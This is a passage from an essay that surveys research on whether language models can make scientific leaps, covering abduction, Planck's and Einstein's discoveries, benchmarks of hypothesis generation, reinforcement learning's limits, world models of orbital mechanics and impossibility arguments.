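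Zahavy's fourth premise relies on what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls *manipulative abduction*, in which a person forms a hypothesis by interacting with a mental model. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching symptoms to a known disease, but denies that they can invent a cause that no one has described yet. His examples are Einstein's accelerating box and the story of Archimedes discovering the principle of buoyancy when he felt the water rise in his bath.

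At most, such examples show that imagined or felt experience can lead to a new principle. The argument works only if nothing else can. Zahavy himself mentions that Johannes Kepler was guided by a Neoplatonic belief in the Sun's central place, which is not a physical sensation. Einstein had never travelled in an accelerating box, and the fact he needed, that all bodies fall at the same rate, had been in books since Galileo.

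Zahavy suggests that interactive world models could provide the missing experience. He mentions Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments where an agent can act and see the results. A future version might let an agent cut the cable of a simulated lift and find out what happens to the objects inside.

Such a simulation probably would not have led to the equivalence principle. If it followed Newton's laws and treated light as unaffected by gravity, objects would fall the same way in an accelerating box and in a box resting on Earth, but a beam of light would appear to curve only in the accelerating box. The simulation would therefore be evidence against the principle.

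A world model trained on video of the real world would do no better, because light crossing a lift three metres wide falls by less than the width of a proton, which no camera could record. Einstein extended the equivalence principle to light without observing this effect, so an important part of his leap went beyond the experience available to him.

### Planck's energy units

Balani and Panda offer a historical counterexample to the fourth premise. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain how much energy a hot object radiates at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the energy keeps rising with frequency, so the total would be infinite. Planck assumed instead that matter and radiation exchange energy only in units of size

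E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. At high frequencies each unit is so large that the available heat rarely supplies one, which keeps the total finite. Balani and Panda argue that a contradiction within the mathematics prompted this assumption, and that it required no imagined physical sensation.

Historians usually describe Planck's motives differently. New measurements at low frequencies had contradicted the formula physicists were using, so Planck found another that fitted and then looked for assumptions that would produce it. The infinite total was not called the ultraviolet catastrophe until 1911. Balani and Panda acknowledge that Planck already had a formula that fitted the data, and that he first regarded the energy units as a mathematical device.

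The usual history of Planck's discovery is still a problem for Zahavy's argument. Planck fitted a formula to data, then worked backwards to a new assumption using a counting method from Ludwig Boltzmann. Everything he used could be written down, so a language model could at least attempt the same step. Planck also relied more on induction than Zahavy's third premise would suggest, although in this case the old formula had clearly failed.

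Balani and Panda argue that a system can generate a truly new axiom only if its errors use up physical resources, so that keeping a bad rule takes more and more energy. Language models don't meet this condition, because they use no more energy for a wrong answer than for a right one.

As evidence, they cite a study by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results, but only 17% of those that required extrapolating to unfamiliar physics. A measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word hardly differed between the two kinds of question.

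This shows that the model's uncertainty predicted its errors poorly, but it does not show that a physical cost would help. Balani and Panda define the cost by comparing the system's answer with the truth, which neither Planck nor a computer has in advance. Once a check has detected an error, a training procedure can penalise it without using extra energy in proportion to the error. Balani and Panda suggest building hardware with the property they describe and testing whether it produces better hypotheses, but they have not done so.

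### Recognising two structures as one

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, challenges the idea that every act of scientific abduction requires continuous physical interaction with the world. Michael Farmer's counterexample is *identity abduction*, the conjecture that two separately developed structures are really the same. To count, a conjecture has to meet four conditions:

- Nobody supplied the match in the prompt or its context.
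- The conjecture states which part of one structure corresponds to which part of the other.
- It has at least one consequence that others can check.
- The check comes after the conjecture.

In Farmer's case, from July 2026, Claude Fable 5 received a figure about gravitational-wave memory, the lasting change in distances after a gravitational wave passes. It was told to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources for ways to improve the theory in the figure.

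The model noticed that a figure showing a pattern of short lines on a sphere resembled maps of weak lensing, in which matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts their images. It conjectured that the figure's central mathematical structure is equivalent to the one cosmologists use to turn those distortions into maps of mass.

The conjecture passed several checks. Once differences in scaling are removed, both structures multiply each pattern on the sphere by an amount proportional to

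(ℓ − 1) × ℓ × (ℓ + 1) × (ℓ + 2),

where ℓ is larger for finer patterns. The product is 24 for ℓ = 2 and 120 for ℓ = 3. It is zero for ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 1, so both structures lose the same information about the coarsest patterns.

Farmer argues that one real case is enough to refute the claim that language models cannot make explanatory leaps. The logic is correct, but it is less certain that this is such a case. A person suggested the search for similar images, and the figure contained labels and equations as well as the drawing. The model had worked on the same research programme before, so Farmer cannot rule out that earlier sessions influenced it. Nobody had independently repeated the checks, and specialists may already have known about the match.

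Even if we accept the case, Zahavy can reply that it isn't the kind of abduction he meant, because both structures already existed in the literature and connecting them adds no new axiom to physics. But Balani and Panda point out that the equivalence principle may itself be an identity of this kind, since it treats inertial and gravitational mass as one quantity. Physics textbooks already contained both concepts and the fact that their values agreed. Einstein's contribution was to see that this agreement needed an explanation, whereas Claude had been told to look for similarities.

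Farmer proposes a benchmark of 30 scientific figures to measure how reliable models are at this. Some figures have known matches in other fields. Others are decoys that look like matches but differ in some essential mathematical property, and a good system should reject them. The benchmark had not been run when Farmer described it, so there is only the single case and no success rate.

### Reasoning and the appearance of reasoning

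Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that models produce plausible hypotheses, some of which may be identical to those a person would propose, but deny that models reach them by abduction. If asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then choose the battery. They argue that it does so because its training text contains many such explanations, and that it has not inferred anything about the car. They describe models as having a random, statistical core and only the appearance of abduction.

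It is hard to see what evidence could count against this view. When models do better than people on reasoning tests, Floridi and colleagues suggest that the models have seen many similar examples. They interpret newer models' better explanations as closer imitation. If developers added a component for abduction, the researchers would take that as confirmation that ordinary models lack it.

They do make one testable prediction, which is that people can adapt to a problem with an unfamiliar twist while models may fail. Researchers could describe a world in made-up words, so that learned associations such as "smoke" with "fire" don't help, then change one piece of evidence and check whether the model's explanation changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

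The tester could also see whether the model uses its hypothesis to choose an experiment, and whether it abandons the hypothesis if the result contradicts it. In UltraDiscovery, GPT-5.6 Sol withdrew a claim after a further observation contradicted it, though it never found the hidden law.

Researchers can also look inside the model. If they found the activity that represents a hypothesis and altered it, the model's later conclusions should change to match. Anthropic's experiments on known and unknown names show that this kind of intervention is possible, though so far it works only partially.

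A model could pass all these tests and still generate its text by sampling from a probability distribution. "Statistical" would then describe how the model reasons, and would not be grounds for denying that it does. The distinction matters mainly for predicting how well a model will do on problems unlike those in its training text.

### How well models find simple explanations

Sun and Saparov (2025) test models with made-up words in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* Their benchmark, InAbHyD, describes an invented hierarchy of concepts with some facts missing, and the model must supply facts that explain a set of observations. In one example, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy.

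A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. That accounts for everything but misses the common cause. Sun and Saparov therefore measure quality as

average uses of each proposed fact ÷ average uses of each fact in the simplest explanation.

The single rule about dalpists explains three observations, so it scores 3/3, or 1. Each of the three narrower statements explains only one, so together they score 1/3.

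On the simplest trees, all the models scored above 80%. When several facts were missing and the tree had one more level, every model in that comparison except GPT-4o fell below 50%, although the average number of missing facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason before answering, did better than Llama 3 70B, but they still often explained every observation without finding the simplest explanation. Common mistakes included reversing a rule, such as turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats", and offering an observation as its own explanation.

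Training on similar problems improved a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 percentage points on the simplest trees but only 1.5 on the most complex. This gives Zahavy some support, because compression should favour replacing several narrow rules with one general rule, and the models often failed to do that.

Sun and Saparov conclude that models' explanations are less parsimonious than people's. However, they only asked people to choose the best of three explanations for each of 100 problems, not to solve the problems themselves. The benchmark, InAbHyD, also provides all the concepts, such as "dalpist", which makes finding a rule about them much easier. Success on it would therefore not show that a model can introduce a new concept.

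Salimi and colleagues tested models on more realistic tasks. Given a list of possible diagnoses, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct one among its top three 98.7% of the time. When it had to propose the diagnoses itself, it did so 63% of the time. Strict matching of disease names may explain part of this difference, but the difference fits the distinction between selecting hypotheses and generating them. Selection was also difficult when the clues were spread through a long story. In a set of murder mysteries, the best model identified the culprit 68% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

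The survey also pools results from three earlier studies, with a median accuracy of 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. This fits poorly with Zahavy's view that models have mastered induction and lack only abduction. The studies used different tasks, and finding a rule from a few examples is harder than the statistical pattern matching he has in mind, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But Einstein's problem also offered few examples, and on such problems the models' weakness does not seem limited to abduction.

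### Better prediction within old frameworks

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* extends the worry from single discoveries to science as a whole, arguing that current AI improves predictions within existing theories but is not designed to replace those theories with simpler ones. Maxwell replaced a collection of laws about electricity and magnetism with a few equations, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected and eventually led to radio. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted those measurements perfectly without leading anyone to radio. Asimov Press calls the danger "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while researchers become less able to ask new kinds of question.

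In one of the essay's examples, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them in low-lying districts. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected there, but those districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on his records might have predicted deaths more accurately than he did, but the records were organised around air, and explaining the deaths required a different variable, water. Farr accepted the role of water in the 1866 epidemic, when he could compare deaths by the company that supplied each district's water.

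The example applies best to systems that learn from a fixed table of measurements. A language model's training text also contains rejected theories, arguments between rival schools and ideas from unrelated fields. Charles Darwin drew on Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's account of competition for resources, and the training text includes work by all three. A language model is therefore less confined to one field's vocabulary than a system trained on Farr's records would be, but training on an idea doesn't ensure that the model will use it in the right place.

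Better prediction also can't settle every choice between theories. Lorentz's ether theory initially explained the known experiments about as well as Einstein's special relativity, so a system that judged them only by their fit to the data would have had no reason to prefer either. To choose, it would have needed another standard, such as simplicity or Deutsch's requirement that a good explanation be hard to vary.

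*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) finds that AI's contributions to physics have developed in the opposite order to human physics. People first learned to predict patterns, then found laws that described them, and later found principles from which the laws follow. Early AI systems discovered explicit formulas, but the emphasis has since moved to neural networks that predict well and are hard to interpret.

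This trend reflects what developers chose to build, so it doesn't show that AI can't find principles. Language models have also produced results in the older style, including GPT-5.2's formula in theoretical physics. But the trend could make gaps harder to find. Physicists could see the conflict between Newton's and Maxwell's theories because both men had written down their assumptions. If two neural networks predicted gravity and light equally well without stating any laws, a physicist would have much more trouble noticing that their implicit assumptions about time conflicted.

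## Missing component or limit of scaling

Zahavy thinks language models lack something needed to invent a theory like general relativity, and that interactive world models might supply it. Others expect more training of the present kind to be enough, while some doubt that anything built on a language model will ever invent such a theory. Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, links the optimism about further training to studies in which performance improved predictably with more data, parameters and computing. The doubt often goes back to the "stochastic parrots" thesis of Emily Bender and colleagues, who hold that models only recombine statistical patterns.

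### Three hypotheses

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and current training suffice | Finding gaps and changing representations improve with each generation of models | These abilities stay flat for several generations while others improve |
| A component is missing | Adding the component to an unchanged model helps greatly, and enlarging the model without it does not | The component changes little, or larger models catch up without it |
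| The approach has a fixed limit | Neither larger models nor additions help | A clear success of a kind that critics had ruled out beforehand |

What counts as scaling rather than a new component changes over time. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers was once a new addition and is now a standard training stage after pretraining, so both those who favor scaling and those who think a component is missing can take credit for its successes.

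A single success could refute the fixed-limit hypothesis if its defenders have specified what would count as one. Wyeth did this when he claimed that models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about, and results in mathematics soon refuted his claim. Critics make no prediction if they wait until after each success to decide that it wasn't really novel.

Sutton suggests that the missing component is evaluation, and Zahavy suggests that it is physical experience. Researchers have also tested the training objective, exploration in reinforcement learning, and world models as candidates. The evidence on learning that continues after deployment is less direct.

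### Training on the next token

To invent the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers," someone has to think of "sneakers" first, although the word comes last. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that next-token training is a poor way to teach this kind of planning. They tested this claim with artificial tasks in which a program can check whether an answer is valid and new.

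One task, Sibling Discovery, uses a hidden family tree. Each training example lists two siblings and then their parent, such as (a₂, a₇, A). The model has to produce new triples that fit the same tree. The easiest method is to pick a parent and then any two of its children. If there are m parents with n children each, this requires learning only m × n parent-child links.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training leads the model away from this method. By the time the model has to predict the parent, both siblings are already visible, so it only needs to recall whose children they are, and training doesn't encourage it to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which children can follow a₂, and likewise for every other child. With m parents of n children each, there are about m × n² such pairs. For 10 parents with 100 children each, that is about 100,000 pairs, compared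 with 1,000 parent-child links. However, a model that has seen a₇ with both a₂ and a₉ could infer that a₂ and a₉ are siblings, so the argument is not a proof.

The proposed remedy, *multi-token* training, hides the answer and makes the model predict all its tokens at once, so the model can't use the siblings to predict the parent. Nagarajan and colleagues combined this with ordinary next-token training and measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. For a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the share rose nearly fivefold on Sibling Discovery and on a similar task about triangles. With next-token training alone, the model had failed mainly by repeating its training examples. Multi-token training helped a much smaller model far less or not at all.

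Nagarajan and colleagues also changed the source of randomness, which is normally the sampling of each token. They put a random string in front of every training example and used new strings in the test. The model then gave varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token, and in some settings it did better than with ordinary sampling. The researchers do not know why this works, since the strings were unrelated to the examples. They speculate that early randomness lets a model settle on one idea before it starts writing.

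These results give the missing-component hypothesis limited support. Nagarajan and colleagues describe next-token training as inefficient with data rather than incapable, and they expect its disadvantage to shrink as the training set grows, as believers in scale would predict. The new triples also follow the same pattern as the old ones, so the task involves no representation change. The experiments did not test models that reason before answering. Such a model could write "sneakers" in its notes and then compose the joke, though Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out candidates one by one is practical when there are very many.

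### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and learns from their results, so it could in principle find methods that nobody taught it, as programs that learned Go this way did. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same by comparing models before and after such training. The comparison used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

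The trained models did better than the original *base* models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

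Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because when they read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems from one test, they found at least one correct answer with a valid argument for 24 of them.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the usual method has trouble going further. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt influences training according to its *advantage*:

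advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the spread of rewards in the group.

If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, also found that training reinforces solutions that were already likely and suppresses rare ones, so learning to solve some problems can make a model worse at others.

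### Longer training, teachers and partial credit

One reply to Yue and colleagues was to train for longer. The ProRL project reported that prolonged training let a model solve puzzles on which its base model had done poorly. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) then tested two ProRL models and several others on school-level competition problems that their base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, and gave each trained model the same number of attempts.

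| Trained model | Training method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL, version 2 (trained for longer) | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning with more exploration | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Worked solutions from a stronger model | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Worked solutions from a stronger model | 116 | 66% |

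Luck could account for some of the smaller gains. If a base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. An unchanged model could therefore appear to solve a few new problems when tested again.

The last two rows suggest that small models can learn the missing solutions but are bad at finding them. However, a teacher can only fill a model gap, because when nobody in the field knows the answer, no stronger model can provide worked solutions.

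Partial credit can sometimes replace a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a computer game about sorting robots, so that no solutions in it could appear in the training data. On one type of problem, a 4-billion-parameter model never succeeded in 128 attempts, and it learned nothing when rewarded only for programs that passed every test. The researchers then rewarded it for each test a program passed, before switching back to rewarding only perfect programs. For about 450 further steps, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

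This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never add an ability. The trained models also handled harder versions of familiar tasks and some new combinations, but they remained weak on tasks that required a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found near-zero accuracy in most tests of such tasks.

The evidence on combining skills is mixed. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. But in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers learned to build expressions with structures they had not seen in training. The difference may come from the training problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also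 improves the separate skills, but that training only on the separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them.

### A partial resolution

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) reconciled many of these results by training small models from scratch, which let the researchers know exactly what pretraining had covered. The models first learned arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made correct answers more reliable, but the models solved no more problems when given 128 attempts at each. When they practiced on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, they also solved more problems with 15 to 20. Practice on problems that were much too hard for them did not help in this way.

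Later studies mostly fit this account. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both ways. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on one method levelled off at 50% to 60% on harder problems, while the model trained on both learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. None of the models developed a new method.

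In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts per problem solved all 29 of the easy mathematics problems that reinforcement learning had appeared to make solvable. The study also found that sustained training added a modest amount of real reasoning ability. Cai and colleagues got a larger effect by combining reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions from a stronger model, on problems near the limit of what the learner could solve. After three rounds, their method had raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point.

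In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues still described the question as open in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Their base model solved 10% of a set of competition problems on the first attempt, and the trained version solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. The score rose to 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its score from 10% to 13.2%.

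Such changes can be large enough to produce discoveries. Suppose a proof requires 100 correct decisions, and a model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of finding the proof is about 1 in 10³⁰. If training raises the success rate to 98% per decision, the chance becomes 13%. Every step was already possible before training, but finding the whole proof would have taken far too many attempts. Whether the improvement counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined, but it makes the proof practical to find.

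The experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, while leading companies' models are larger and trained for much longer. But the results give a reason to expect trouble with field gaps, where the first attempts often all fail and nobody knows how to award partial credit.

### Orbits without gravity

A model might need to represent how the world works, not just what tends to come next. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the orbits by a force between bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The same law also helps explain tides and the paths of cannonballs.

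In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It worked like a language model, except that its tokens were coordinates. It predicted planets' positions nearly perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

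They found a similar result with the board game Othello. A network trained on lists of moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one, so the network had learned little beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues also tried three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Force multiplied by r² is constant within one such system, so a model that recognised the pattern would have needed only one value. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, but they failed to recognise it here. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that the team asked whether models had made the leap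 to world models so far, not whether they could.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result from a similar network after three changes. They supplied positions as continuous numbers instead of thousands of unrelated tokens, added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors, and limited its input to the last two positions. They could then read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When the input included 100 positions, the activity instead encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit.

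The restriction to two positions did much of the work. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without working out the acceleration, which gives the force. Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they knew this about Newton's mechanics. Someone facing an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the network does not state the law, and that they had to know what to look for inside it. Finding the force there does not show that the network would use it on a new task, which Vafa and colleagues tested.

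The network that was given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one that computed forces. Rewarding accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, which supports Asimov Press's worry that better prediction need not lead to better theories. A suitable constraint, rather than more data, led the second network to Newton's description.

### Learning that persists

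An ordinary chatbot keeps the same parameters from one conversation to the next, whereas a scientist who spends a month on a failed approach gains better judgement from it. Continual learning, which Sutton wants, is therefore another candidate for the missing component.

Saved notes can make up for some of this. In the work on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff used an AI tool to pass useful insights between groups of agents without having to change any agent's parameters. In UltraDiscovery, the models kept their notes through every reset, but none found the hidden label without help. Forgetting was therefore not the only obstacle, although notes may preserve conclusions better than they preserve skill.

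In the Manufactoria experiment, changing the model's parameters took it from no successes in 128 attempts to nearly complete mastery. But it learned slowly. At the study's usual settings, the 450 steps before the breakthrough involved about 350,000 attempts. This was practical because a program could check each attempt in moments, but a laboratory that runs one experiment a week can't train a model this way.

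Cai and colleagues' three rounds of training are probably the best evidence from 2026 that such learning can accumulate, because each round began by measuring what the model could now do and then taught it something slightly harder. However, this happened during training with a teacher, not during research. Repeated training also risks displacing old skills with new ones. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same long series of related research problems and let one update its parameters while the other could only keep notes.

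### What impossibility proofs leave open

Some researchers hope to settle this question mathematically. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses results from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A language model is a program, so it must fail on some of these questions.

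A related argument, *diagonalisation*, starts with a list of all possible models and a list of questions. One then defines the correct answer to question 1 as different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as different from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

Both arguments are valid, but they do not distinguish models from people. People have no general method for telling which programs stop, either. Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematicians can see truths that are beyond any program, but most logicians reject his argument.

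A system also needs to answer only some questions, not all of them, to make discoveries. A simple program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, and it would eventually prove every theorem that has a proof. Computability theory does not rule out discovery even by this program, though it would take far too long. Yue and colleagues note that randomly sampled tokens would likewise eventually spell out any solution. A practical limit must therefore concern how many attempts a system needs, or whether a person or program can recognise a successful one.

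The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Vafa and colleagues take as their starting point, has a similar weakness as an objection. According to the theorem, no learning method, including the human brain, beats another when we average over every pattern the world could follow. People can learn because the world follows only some of those patterns, and their expectations partly match it. The theorem implies that a learner needs suitable expectations, but not that language models lack them.

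Proofs about hallucination also leave the question open, because they limit only the reliability of a model's unchecked statements, and a verifier can discard the false ones and keep the true ones. To settle the question, a proof would have to cover a model together with its proof checkers and experiments, and show that the whole system needs so many more attempts than people do that it is impractical.

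### What has improved

The rapid progress in mathematics during 2025 and 2026 is the strongest evidence for scale. But besides being larger, newer models had more reinforcement learning, more time to reason and, in some cases, thousands of agents working together, so the trend does not show which change mattered most.

ARIA's tests are easier to interpret because Albert's design stayed the same while newer models generally found more of its hidden rules. In Zyskind's experiment, more capable models were also better at judging whether a research question was open. These results suggest that some abilities needed for discovery improve with the model itself.

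Other improvements came from outside the model. With library access, two search tools found many more relevant papers, and GPT-6 Astra labelled open questions as open far more often when given a template. Claude Fable 5.1 predicted UltraDiscovery's outcome correctly only with more actions and extra help. But models barely improved when Li and colleagues gave them extra procedures for criticising their own theories.

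Some results show no progress yet. No system has proposed UltraDiscovery's hidden label unaided, and all 26 models in Bao and colleagues' study proposed null hypotheses less often than scientists did. These results are consistent with a fixed limit, but the tests are only months old, and researchers would need to repeat them with several generations of models to establish that an ability has stopped improving.

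### The model and the system around it

Many of these disagreements depend on whether people mean the bare model, which turns a prompt into text, or the whole system, which also includes search tools, memory, verifiers and repeated attempts. Sutton's criticism, for example, concerns only the bare model, so the results of a whole system like AlphaEvolve don't contradict it.

The same ambiguity affects pass@k, which counts a problem as solved even if the one correct answer among 128 can be identified only with an answer key. In mathematics, a proof checker can be used instead, but finding the correct conjecture about a disease may take 128 experiments.

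A language model that can't make discoveries alone may still make them as part of a larger system, just as few scientists would discover much without instruments, libraries or colleagues. If an engineer adds a verifier once and the system then works on a thousand problems, the verifier counts as part of the system. But a person who has to choose each question, notice when the agents are stuck and decide which results are interesting is still doing some of the discovering.

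Researchers could separate these contributions by running the same model with and without each component, and by recording every human instruction. Most reports of AI discoveries do neither, and show only what a model, its software and its users achieved together. That is enough to establish that a result is new, but not to identify what the model still lacks.
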